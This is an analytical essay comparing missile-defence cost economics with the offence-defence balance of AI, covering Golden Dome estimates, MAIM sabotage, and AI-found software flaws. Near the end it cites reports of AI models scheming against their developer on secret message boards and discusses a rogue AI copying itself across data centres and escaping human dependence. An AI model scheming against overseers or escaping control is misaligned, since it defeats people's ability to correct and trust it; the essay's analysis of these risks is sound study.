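Reusable rockets have made reaching orbit much cheaper since the 1980s, and advocates often cite this as a reason to try again. CBO said in May 2025 that lower launch costs could cut earlier cost estimates for a space layer by up to 40 per cent, according to Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025). CBO also warned that a defence against larger arsenals would probably need many more interceptors than those estimates allowed for.

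The 2026 estimate already includes most of the benefit of cheaper launches. It assumes a launch price of $500 per kilogram, which new heavy rockets such as SpaceX's Starship might achieve. At that price, launches make up less than 5 per cent of the total cost, so making them free would only reduce it from $74 billion per missile to a little over $70 billion.

Launch costs matter more in Lair and colleagues' estimate because their interceptors are so cheap. They assume about $4,200 per kilogram, close to what customers pay for a Falcon 9 today. At that price, launching a 715 kg satellite costs more than twice as much as the interceptor. If the price fell to $500 per kilogram, the 20-year cost of defence per Chinese missile would drop from $5.3 billion to about $2.1 billion. Even then, the defender would pay more than 20 times the $90 million assumed for the missile.

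### Why the Pentagon's figure is so much lower

General Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. He said of CBO's $1.2 trillion estimate, "They're not estimating what we're building" (Breaking Defense, *CBO’s $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate based on bad data*, 2026). He complained that CBO had taken old systems, designed to protect small areas overseas, and multiplied them to cover the whole country.

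David Mosher, who runs CBO's national security division, agreed on 19 August 2026 that his staff had estimated the cost of the system described in the executive order, not the one the Pentagon plans. He said the Golden Dome office had so far refused to brief them (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon rebuffed repeated requests for Golden Dome brief*, 2026). The Pentagon's figure also covers half as many years, and may leave out interceptors that the Army and Navy would buy from their own budgets.

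Interceptors in orbit are the largest source of the difference, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. Without them, CBO's system would cost $448 billion over 20 years, Defense One (2026) reports, or about $22 billion a year. That is not far above the $18.5 billion a year that Guetlein's figure implies. His budget therefore looks plausible for a system with few interceptors in orbit, but at CBO's prices it could not pay for close to 7,800 of them.

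Guetlein has told Congress that he won't buy space-based interceptors if they cost too much. He believes the physics works but concedes that he has not yet "proven it's affordable at scale". Estimates of Golden Dome's cost by Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute range from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the interceptors in orbit, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Harrison doubts that prototypes will settle the question of affordability, since they can't show whether the United States could afford to keep up as an enemy adds missiles.

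### Comparing an interceptor with what it protects

Many supporters of missile defence think the cost-exchange ratio is misleading because it leaves out the value of the target. Rumbaugh discusses how the US Navy used $2 million interceptors against $2,000 Houthi drones in the Red Sea, which carried about a tenth of the world's seaborne trade. In one engagement, the destroyer USS *Gravely* shot down a cruise missile with its gun, using ammunition that probably cost less than the missile. To do so, the $2 billion ship and its crew had to let the missile come within a mile.

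Peter Mitchell, an Army officer writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, agrees that the United States needs cheaper weapons against drones. For ballistic missiles, he says analysts should compare the cost of an interceptor with "the loss it prevents". He also wants them to count the attacks that an enemy never makes. In his view, bombers stay away from American bases because air defences would shoot them down, and a tally of interceptors fired would not include that benefit.

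Costlow makes the same case for defending the United States itself. If interceptors stopped ten North Korean warheads headed for American cities, no sensible person would complain that the interceptors had cost more than the missiles. He also objects that critics apply Nitze's test only to missile defence. The Navy still buys $13 billion aircraft carriers, even though an enemy could probably sink one with far cheaper weapons.

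They are right about the value of a single interception, because $360 million is a trivial price for saving a city. But the ratio helps to predict whether the city will still be safe after the attacker responds. If Russia adds one warhead for every four interceptors, as many warheads arrive as before, and the United States has spent its money without preventing any damage.

The reply therefore works for nuclear attack when the attacker can't or won't add enough to overcome the defence. An accidental launch is the clearest case, because no one chooses its size. A coercive strike may be another, because the attacker wants to keep it small. Costlow imagines a defence that can stop 200 missiles, and points out that an enemy who sent more would risk appearing to have started an all-out war.

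Defence can also work against a poor country. Ten more North Korean missiles, each with one warhead and no decoys, would require 40 more GMD interceptors. These would cost $3.6 billion, about a third of one per cent of annual American defence spending, so the United States could keep up for decades even if it spent more than North Korea on each added missile. If each missile carried ten convincing decoys, the interceptors would cost about $40 billion. Stopping the same ten missiles with interceptors in orbit would cost more than $600 billion at CBO's prices, which even a very rich defender would struggle to justify.

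An aircraft carrier is useful against the many enemies who can't sink it. Interceptors may likewise be useful against countries that can't afford to overwhelm them, but that isn't a reason to buy interceptors against Russia.

Attacks that never happen are much harder to count in the nuclear case. American submarines and missiles deter an attack whether or not there are interceptors, so the absence of an attack doesn't show how much the interceptors contributed. Nobody fired a nuclear missile at the United States in the nearly three decades between the end of Safeguard and the arrival of GMD either, when it had no interceptors against long-range missiles.

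### What Russia and China have built since 2002

In March 2018 President Putin unveiled new weapons that he presented as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. One was Avangard, a glider carried to high speed by an ICBM. The glider then swerves through the upper atmosphere, below the altitudes where GMD's kill vehicles work. Another was Burevestnik, a cruise missile whose nuclear reactor should give it enough range to approach from any direction at low altitude. A third, Poseidon, is a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear weapon across an ocean. Russia declared Avangard ready for service in 2019 and announced tests of the other two in October 2025.

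Putin has also suggested that the Sarmat, which will replace the SS-18, could fly over the South Pole and so avoid most American radars and interceptors. Russia carried out its second successful test of the missile in May 2026, after several failures. According to Lair and colleagues, Russia has also given at least five of its mobile ICBM divisions a laser called Peresvet, which can dazzle satellites. American officials say Russia is working on a nuclear weapon that could be placed in low orbit, where an explosion would disable satellites over a wide area.

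China has built about 320 missile silos in three large fields in its northern deserts. In 2021 it also tested a rocket that carried a glider around the world in low orbit before the glider came down. Such a weapon, like the Sarmat, could reach the United States from the south.

These replies have been expensive, and several have taken many years. If Russia had wanted only to defeat GMD, decoys and a few more warheads would have been enough. Supporters of missile defence can fairly say that a small American system led Russia to spend heavily on exotic weapons. But the United States is now also paying to counter them, since Trump's order requires Golden Dome to stop gliders and advanced cruise missiles as well as ballistic ones.

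Russia's cheapest option is to add warheads to the missiles it already has, and no treaty prevents this now that New START has expired. If Russia stopped keeping to the old limits, the United States would need 400 more interceptors to engage every 100 warheads added, at a cost of about $36 billion per 100 warheads.

### Would they have built these weapons anyway?

Moric expects a national missile defence to make Russia and China "double down" on enlarging their arsenals. CBO thinks both could overwhelm its hypothetical system with the forces they already have, but says they might still add missiles to be sure. It also warns that smaller adversaries might build more missiles or better countermeasures.

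The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) rejected the idea that one side's build-up automatically causes another. He argued that a government facing a growing threat responds only if the effort seems worth the sacrifice of its other goals. Costlow adds that senior Russians often say they can already defeat American defences, which would leave them little reason to spend more on doing so.

The design of the new weapons is the best evidence that American defences mattered. Russia would have little use for a nuclear-powered cruise missile or a route over the South Pole unless it feared that its nearly 1,600 ballistic missile warheads might one day fail to get through. The ideas are older than GMD. In the 1980s, Soviet scientists proposed what they called an asymmetric response to SDI, which included anti-satellite weapons, faster-burning missiles and cheap unarmed missiles to draw fire. Chinese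 officials reportedly said they would do the same. Since 44 interceptors posed little danger to Russia, this suggests both countries were preparing for a large American defence that might come later.

American defences explain much less about the number of weapons. If China expected only a fifth of its warheads to survive an American first strike, it would need 55 more to make up for the 11 that GMD can engage, far fewer than 320 silos could launch. The silos make more sense as protection against the first strike itself, because an attacker would have to aim at all of them. Vipin Narang, a former Pentagon official, thinks China also meant them to upset American nuclear planning. Russia had to replace the ageing SS-18 whatever the United States did.

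A larger American system would give China a stronger reason to build more warheads. If a fifth of China's warheads survived a first strike, it would need 500 more than the 620 it has now to offset the defence against 100 warheads that Soofer recommends. New missiles and silos take years to build, so Chinese planners have to act before they know whether the United States will build such a system. Some of the present build-up may already be a response to interceptors that don't yet exist.

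## What people infer about AI from the nuclear case

After about seventy years of effort, the United States could still stop only a small share of a full Russian missile attack, and Russia can add warheads for less than it would cost to intercept them. Many people who worry about AI take this as a warning that other technologies may also heavily favour attack, and that giving defenders better AI might not protect anyone from attackers who also have it.

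Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly compare the birth of nuclear weapons with the possible arrival of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at every kind of mental work. The historian Timothy Garton Ash wrote in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (August 2026) that experts in Silicon Valley expect AI to take off within a couple of years.

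Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, spent a week that summer making nearly the opposite case in an open letter, a newspaper article and an interview (The News International's *Zuckerberg's AI media blitz*, 2026). In *The Future is for Everyone*, he proposes "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He would give everyone superintelligence and rely on people with competing interests to keep one another in check. David Wroe, of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, replied in Open Forum's *Balance of terror* that people spent whole careers finding a stable nuclear strategy for two main players, whereas Zuckerberg's plan would have 8.3 billion. Wroe also pointed out that Zuckerberg exempts biological threats from his strategy.

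In short, Zuckerberg's view is that good AI will stop bad AI. Nuclear weapons are a reason to doubt this, because owning a thousand warheads does almost nothing to stop one already on its way. A nuclear arsenal protects its owner mainly by threatening potential attackers, which doesn't work against an attacker who has nothing to lose or can't be identified.

### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

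The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Physicists couldn't keep the method secret for long, and governments couldn't confiscate all the glass and metal. Some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what happened. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group has ever had one.

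Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes in secret, and no institution can reliably make countries cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

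Bostrom also describes a danger that doesn't depend on weapons spreading. Suppose only large states had nuclear weapons, but submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Whichever side struck first might then escape almost unharmed, so fear alone could start a war. This is offence-dominance in Jervis's timing sense, where the advantage goes to the side that strikes first. With real nuclear weapons, attack is cheaper than defence, but the weapons are hard to make, and submarines have given the largest powers a secure second strike. Bostrom accepts that there may be no technology that protects against nuclear weapons, so the world's safety may depend on those two facts.

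If a discovery ever gave individuals the power of mass destruction, he thinks a general defence would require constant surveillance of everyone, perhaps starting before the discovery was made. He sees little promise in trying to halt technology in general, but the campaign group PauseAI wants to halt AI specifically. Its *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety* argues that attackers have the advantage in hacking, in biology and in whatever a superintelligence might invent, and concludes "let's not build this technology in the first place". The argument about future inventions is the weakest, because a superintelligence's defences would be as hard to predict as its weapons.

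### Superintelligence Strategy and mutual sabotage

The most detailed attempt to apply nuclear strategy to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that AI often favours attack. A new pathogen can spread before anyone develops a cure, and the software that runs power grids and water systems may go unpatched for years. They would let defensive technologies spread freely but keep the most dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, guarding the files that contain trained models and building safeguards into the models.

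Some people cite Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative as evidence that shifting the balance towards defence is hard. It is a fair example for nuclear missiles, but it reveals little about pathogens or power grids, where attackers' advantages have nothing to do with decoys or the price of interceptors.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence between rival states. They think a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project if that could stop the rival from gaining sole control of superintelligence or losing control of it. Each state should therefore expect its rivals to disable any of its AI projects that they see as a threat to their survival. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the stand-off between nuclear powers that each have a secure second strike.

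The sabotage could escalate in stages. A state would first spy on the rival's project, then secretly corrupt its data or make its chips fail. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons, and finally bomb the data centre or threaten other targets. The paper describes data centres as very hard to protect. Those above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

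Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on offence having the advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares it with the ABM Treaty, under which the superpowers agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles, and suggests that states should likewise agree not to fortify their data centres. The comparison is limited because the treaty didn't end the superpowers' competition in warheads.

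MAIM also differs from nuclear retaliation in its timing. A second strike punishes an attack that has already happened, so a state with submarines at sea can wait to find out whether a warning is real. Sabotage is a form of denial, so it has to come before the rival's project succeeds. A state that waits too long may lose its only chance, while the rival has good reason to hurry or to hide its work. This is closer to Bostrom's dangerous world, in which striking first is an advantage, than to the Cold War stand-off between submarines.

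The saboteur must also know when to act. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but there is no agreed sign that an AI project has become dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on the stages of escalation and to allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a project without revealing its secrets. Those measures would help, but a developer with copies of its model elsewhere might still recover from an attack on one data centre, and bombing a nuclear-armed country would risk nuclear war. Secret sabotage is a more believable threat than bombing, but the other side must know about the threat to be deterred.

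### The case that defence keeps up

*The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (Tabarrok, 2023) draws on a longer history than the nuclear age, comparing the share of the world's population killed in war each year from 1400 to 2013. The share varies a lot but shows almost no long-term trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. Tabarrok finds similar stability in cybersecurity and biological attacks, and thinks people who expect AI to be different have to explain why.

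His own explanation is that almost every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to protect its own computers. A technology that makes attack easier therefore both strengthens and endangers the same people, so it may not change the balance of power much.

This fits nuclear weapons well. A government that launched a first strike couldn't protect its own cities from retaliation. But the nuclear case also undermines Tabarrok's evidence. Nuclear weapons gave attackers an enormous advantage on cost, yet his graph shows no lasting jump in deaths. So a steady death rate doesn't prove that the balance between attack and defence stayed the same. Ben Stewart made a similar objection in reply to Tabarrok on the Effective Altruism Forum. He listed castles, cannons, machine guns and tanks as technologies that seem to have shifted the balance, and said that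 many other things also affect how many people die in wars.

Another commenter, gwern, noted that a full-scale nuclear war is missing from the graph "for obvious reasons". Scientists have also devised nuclear weapons far worse than any that governments built, such as bombs designed to leave large areas uninhabitable. Governments had no practical use for them, and so few countries could have built them that their restraint is weak evidence of what a larger number of owners would do.

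The most serious reply is that some attackers have nothing to defend. Wei Dai gave the example of someone who wants to destroy the world with a pathogen designed by AI. David Manheim agreed and concluded that Tabarrok's explanation of the past is a reason to worry more about biological weapons. Even *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a sympathetic reply, accepts that the balance greatly affects whether people could resist an AI system that turned against them.

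A commenter called finm suggested that speed might change the balance between attack and defence. If both become ten times faster, neither gains, unless part of the defence can't speed up. That part is often the people involved, as in boost-phase missile defence, where they have little time to decide whether to launch interceptors.

Even if defence doesn't catch up by itself, governments and companies might help it do so. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls for "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up the technologies that protect people instead of slowing everything down. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* gives a good case for this idea before criticising it. Society usually makes a technology safe by trying early versions and fixing what goes wrong, but it can't let a pandemic or a hostile superintelligence loose as an experiment.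 It is also hard to predict which attacks will become possible, but widely available vaccines and better tools for finding software flaws would be useful against many of them, and might discourage people from attacking at all.

Two of the leading AI companies already take the approach seriously. OpenAI uses Buterin's phrase to describe its biodefence work. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that biology currently favours attack but that new technology could conceivably change this.

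Missile interceptors are a warning to supporters of defensive technology, because a defence can alarm a rival by threatening its ability to retaliate. In the essay's invented example, a country builds walls against one neighbour. A second neighbour had never dared to use its biological weapons because the disease could spread back across the border. It realises that the walls would now stop that spread, so it can use them. A vaccine that only one country had might have a similar effect.

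The essay also argues that a technology has no single offence-defence balance, because the costs depend on who is fighting and what they want. In another example, seizing half of a country costs an invader three times what it costs to defend, but seizing all of it costs the same as defending it. The balance in missile defence also depends on the opponent, since GMD is far more useful against North Korea than against Russia. Advocates of defensive acceleration should therefore ask which attackers a particular defence would stop and how everyone else would respond. Vaccines and software patches that everybody can use do better by this standard than interceptors.

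### How AI differs from a warhead

Some critics reject the comparison itself. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that both technologies could cause catastrophes and need scarce physical inputs (enriched uranium or plutonium for bombs, specialised chips for advanced AI), but they think the differences matter more.

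Unlike nuclear technology, AI has no clear line between peaceful and harmful uses. A country can run nuclear power stations without making bomb-grade material, and the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this distinction. An AI model that helps chemists find drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Reactors and centrifuges are hard to move across a border secretly, whereas anyone can download a model once its developer has released it, and removing the safeguards is cheap. Private companies also dominate AI. In 2023, they built 51 notable machine-learning models, while governments built two.

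Klyman and Piliero would therefore put more effort into rules of behaviour than into stopping the technology from spreading. They point to the US-Soviet agreement on dangerous manoeuvres at sea, which limited what warships did without limiting the ships themselves. They still see some use for the nuclear precedent. The United States shared with the Soviet Union the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons, and it might share AI safety technology with China.

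A warhead also does its harm at one moment, after somebody orders a launch. AI has no equivalent moment, because people use it continuously, mostly for harmless work, and the same model can help an attacker and a defender at once. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concludes that AI's potential for attack or defence isn't inherent, but depends on how people develop, use and control it. Even Hendrycks and colleagues, who rely heavily on the nuclear comparison, describe one way of losing control of AI that involves no launch. Governments and companies hand over more and more decisions to AI, each for a sensible reason, until they can't take them back, and the threat of retaliation can't deter this because nobody has attacked.

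These differences weaken the comparison without making AI any safer. If AI is harder to contain than plutonium because it can be copied, people who use the nuclear analogy may be too optimistic about restricting it. But AI can protect people in many ways that a warhead can't, such as by repairing faulty software or helping to design a vaccine.

### Writing the inference out

The argument from nuclear weapons to restrictions on AI runs roughly as follows.

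1. No affordable defence can protect a country's cities from a major nuclear power.
2. So some technologies favour attack, however much defenders spend.
3. Advanced AI is such a technology, or will give people weapons of that kind.
4. So giving defenders the same AI won't prevent catastrophe.
5. So governments must restrict dangerous AI or deter people from using it.

The evidence for the claim about cities is strong, and a single case is enough to prove that such technologies exist, but it can't show how common they are. Missile defence also fails for particular reasons, including cheap decoys and the enormous damage one warhead can do. An AI-enabled attack that lacked those features might be much easier to stop. Most cyberattacks, for example, do limited damage even when they succeed, so a defence that stopped 90 per cent of them would be valuable.

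The argument depends mostly on the claim that AI favours offence as nuclear missiles do, and facts about missiles can't establish that. The claim needs evidence from biology, cybersecurity and other fields where people might use AI to do harm. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* suggests that the answer may also change with how much each side invests. According to an article in War on the Rocks, past forecasts of how new technology would shift the balance have often been wrong, which should make people on both sides of the argument less confident.

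People also infer too quickly that a weak defence leads to catastrophe. Nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, although defence against them has remained poor. Luck may have played a part, as some Cold War historians believe, but few states hold the weapons, and each has had reason to fear retaliation. Whether AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons depends heavily on whether the people and systems that might use it are also few and have reason to fear retaliation.

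### Who would hold back, and why

The number of holders matters because any one of them could attack alone. The table below assumes, purely for illustration, that each holder has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of attacking in a given year.

| Holders | Chance of at least one attack in a year | Chance that one succeeds if defences stop 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
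| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

A defence that stops nine attacks in ten offsets at most a tenfold increase in the number of holders. Deterrence and restraint can keep the risk low without any defence when there are nine holders, but with 10,000, even a good defence isn't enough if each attack is catastrophic. The number of holders is the main reason Bostrom's imaginary bombs are so much more dangerous than real ones.

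The conditions that make nuclear deterrence work also hold fairly well for AI among states. Klyman and Piliero reported in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Both have nuclear weapons, so either would have to consider retaliation before using AI to attack the other on a large scale. But a victim may not be able to tell who carried out a cyberattack, and a state can't credibly threaten to punish an attacker it can't identify. Deterrence would also weaken if AI helped one side find the other's submarines or shoot down its missiles.

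Small groups are much harder to deter. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and had also tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. A group like that might welcome its own destruction, and it has no cities to threaten. The number of such groups with access to powerful AI could also grow quickly, because older models are often free to download. Zuckerberg's balance of power is least convincing for groups like these. Kobe Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, objects that the plan would put something like a "machine god" in the pocket of everyone, including people who mean harm.

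However, access to AI does not by itself give someone a weapon. Making a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and a place to work. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else would need a machine for it. Such controls could keep the number of people able to carry out an attack small even if millions had the AI. They would do less to prevent cyberattacks, which need little more than a computer.

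Ordinary people might also struggle to use their own AI for protection. In the forum post *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, Thiessen points out that an AI guarding his home couldn't just wait for attacks, because another AI might cut off the electricity or disable its processor. It would have to watch and control much of the world outside. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* adds that a defending AI would have to obey the law, so it might be unable to stop one that didn't. Police forces and armies have wider powers, but Zuckerberg's plan is meant to avoid concentrating power in institutions like these.

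The nuclear precedent applies least well to an AI system acting on its own. The technology newsletter Platformer criticised Zuckerberg for treating safety as a matter of who has power over AI, when people might lose control of the systems themselves. It cited reports that OpenAI's models had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards. If a system like that escaped, it could copy itself to many data centres, so the number of holders could grow without any person deciding to share it.

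Retaliation might still deter such a system, if it wanted to keep running and expected people to find and shut down all its copies. For now it would also depend on people to maintain its power stations and make its chips, so it would lose a great deal by destroying the economy. Hendrycks and colleagues think capable robots could eventually end that dependence. The system would then have much less to lose than any nuclear-armed government, since it wouldn't need clean air, harvests or living people.

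## Whether offence keeps its advantage as both sides grow

AI could make both attackers and defenders much stronger by giving them the same cheap tools. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, a 2019 paper by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe of Oxford University, examines who gains when both sides grow. In the two cases they modelled most closely, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later. They think missile defence is probably an exception, in which attackers keep gaining. So it matters a good deal whether AI-enabled attacks resemble missile attacks or the other cases.

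### Measuring the balance at different sizes

Garfinkel and Dafoe use a formula that economists call a contest success function, F(A, D), for how much success an attacker can expect if it invests A and the defender invests D. Success might mean territory taken or computers broken into, and the investments might be dollars, soldiers or hours of work.

The balance between offence and defence can change as both sides spend more, even if they increase their spending in proportion. Earlier writers often described the balance as a single ratio, such as $3 of attack to overcome $1 of defence, which assumes that if $3 million beats $1 million, $6 million must beat $2 million. But if a wall covers only half of a border, an invader can walk round it, so building the second half is worth far more than building the first. France didn't extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because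 of the cost, and Germany invaded through the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

They therefore hold the ratio of the two sides' investments fixed and calculate how the attacker's success changes as both grow. In one version of their invasion model, a border has ten crossing points, each with room for ten battalions. The invader loses two battalions for each defending battalion it destroys. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly.

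If each side has ten battalions, the defender has one at each crossing. The invader sends all ten to a single crossing, loses two and gets eight through. With 20 each, the invader attacks two crossings and gets 12 through. With 40 each, only eight get through, and with 50 each, none do, because the defender now has enough battalions at every crossing to stop the attack.

### Searching for the same hundred flaws

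The software model works in much the same way. Attackers look for zero-days, which are flaws that the software's developers don't know about. Defenders look for flaws in order to fix them. If a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D, then the number of zero-days the attacker can expect to hold is

A × (N − D) / N

because the defender has missed each of the attacker's flaws with probability (N − D)/N. The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws.

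| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attacker holds | Flaws an attacker must find to expect one zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | Impossible |

As both sides grow, the attacker's stock of zero-days rises until each side finds half of the 100 flaws, and then it falls. But the attacker still has as many zero-days when each side finds 90 flaws as when each finds ten. If a single zero-day is enough to do serious harm, even finding 99 flaws doesn't make the defender safe, because an equally capable attacker will almost certainly have found the one that the defender missed. The defender therefore has to find practically every flaw, a standard as strict as the near-perfection that critics demand of missile defence.

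The model assumes that the two sides find flaws independently of each other, that nobody adds new flaws, and that defenders fix every flaw they find. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed some of their assumptions and still found the same basic pattern. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better, because the attacker finds fewer flaws that the defender missed.

### Why missiles are different

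Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern, though it might also arise without them.

1. A defender who fully covers a point can stop an attack there.
2. With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
3. At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a poorly covered point.
4. The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, but success at any one point is worth something.

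Garfinkel and Dafoe's missile example is a warship that defends itself with interceptors, which is a simpler case than a country facing ICBMs. The points are the paths along which a missile could reach the ship. An interceptor that hits stops its missile, but some interceptors miss, and every missile that gets through does damage. To cover every path, the ship would have to surround itself with a "virtual wall" of interceptors, which would get in one another's way and might destroy one another. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore doubt that the defender could ever reach the stage where further growth helps it.

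Until it does, the average number of missiles that hit is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of missiles, D is the number of interceptors, P is an interceptor's chance of hitting and Q is the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship. If both sides double their numbers, D/A stays the same and the number of hits doubles.

The same formula can also describe the earlier GMD example, in which 44 interceptors, each with a 0.55 chance of hitting, face 11 warheads and no decoys. If Q is 1, an average of 0.45 warheads get through. With ten times as many warheads and interceptors, the average rises to 4.5, and the chance that at least one warhead gets through rises from 37 to 99 per cent.

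However, the share of warheads that get through is 4 per cent in both cases. Growth favours the attacker here because one warhead can destroy a city, so the number that get through matters more than the share. A defender protecting a field of missile silos mainly cares what fraction survives, so growth on both sides would make little difference.

The defender could also fire more interceptors at each warhead. To keep the average number of warheads getting through at 0.45 against an attack of 110, it would need about seven interceptors per warhead instead of four, or roughly 760 in all. The defence would have to grow about seventeenfold to match a tenfold increase in the attack, which is a disadvantage but not a hopeless one for a rich country. Decoys and the price of interceptors do more to explain why defence against Russia looks hopeless, and the warship model includes neither. The model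 also covers only a single exchange of fire, so it can't represent a defender who waits to see which interceptors missed. The paper suggests that adding more rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but it doesn't explore this in depth.

### Why drones might be different again

If a swarm of cheap armed drones attacked an aircraft carrier that had its own defensive swarm, Garfinkel and Dafoe think the carrier would have a better chance of covering every approach than a missile defence does. Its drones could coordinate their movements to avoid collisions, hover where needed and fight several attackers in turn, whereas an interceptor can be used only once. Larger swarms would probably help attackers at first and might later help defenders, which Garfinkel and Dafoe call "plausible but far from certain".

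This argument is reasonable for a single ship, because the space around it is small. It is much weaker for a country, whose defenders would have to fill the air around every possible target. Even for a ship, an attacker could send its whole swarm at one side, so the defenders would need either very large numbers or enough warning to move to that side. Guns and other weapons may matter more than defending drones.

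In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) expect the theory to be most useful where AI gives both sides more of something they already have. New kinds of weapon are harder to predict, because armies and hackers learn to use them by trial and error.

### What to look for in other fields

In the software model, both sides search the same 100 flaws and the attacker can't add any. A missile attacker adds another path to defend with every launch, so the defender's work is never finished. Decoys make this worse because they multiply the defender's targets at almost no cost. And if one failure is catastrophic, stopping most of an attack helps the defender little.

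A field that has all of these features should behave like missile defence. The table gives rough answers for four fields.

| Field | Is there a fixed set of gaps to close? | Can targets multiply cheaply? | Is one failure enough for catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defending cities from ICBMs | No | Yes, through decoys and extra warheads | Yes |
| Defending a ship from drones | Perhaps, in the space around the ship | Yes, if drones stay cheap | Usually not |
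| Finding flaws in software | Yes, if the code stays the same | Yes, as developers add code | Occasionally |
| Stopping a pandemic | Partly, by blocking routes of infection | Yes, because infections spread | Only if nobody contains it early |

In software, the people who add new flaws are mostly on the defenders' side. They could write less code or check it more carefully, whereas a missile defender cannot control how many decoys the attacker releases.

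### Software flaws found and fixed in 2026

Firefox is the best evidence that defenders can approach the favourable end of the curve. In April 2026 its maker, Mozilla, released fixes for 271 flaws that an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found in the browser. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* accepts that attackers have had the advantage until now, because a browser has too many places to attack for people to check them all. It argues that AI removes this advantage by making every flaw easy to find, and that "the defects are finite". Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

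Many defenders can't yet do this. By May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 97 of them, according to figures reproduced by the security mailing list Openwall (2026). By 2 November, the company had reported 5,087, of which 629 had patches, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The share with patches doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without them tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The company's models had produced nearly 38,000 candidate flaws in all, most of which nobody outside the company had reviewed.

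VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this counts only the flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. Neither figure shows how many users have installed the patches. Many of the reports are recent, so the share patched should rise as maintainers work through them.

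The software model's results depend heavily on this delay. Suppose each side finds the same number of the 100 flaws, but defenders patch only half of those they find. If each side finds 50, the attacker can use about 38 flaws, and if each side finds all 100, the attacker can use 50. Growth starts to favour the defender only if defenders patch more than half of the flaws they find, so AI that finds flaws without helping anyone fix them could leave attackers better off.

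Mozilla could put a large team to work on its patches, but one person maintains radare2, a program with over a million lines of code, as a hobby. In *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), the maintainer describes fixing everything an OpenAI tool found early in the year, then receiving 372 more reports from Anthropic's scanner in October. None that he checked was a false alarm. His experience suggests that a defender can fix every flaw one tool finds and still leave many others undiscovered.

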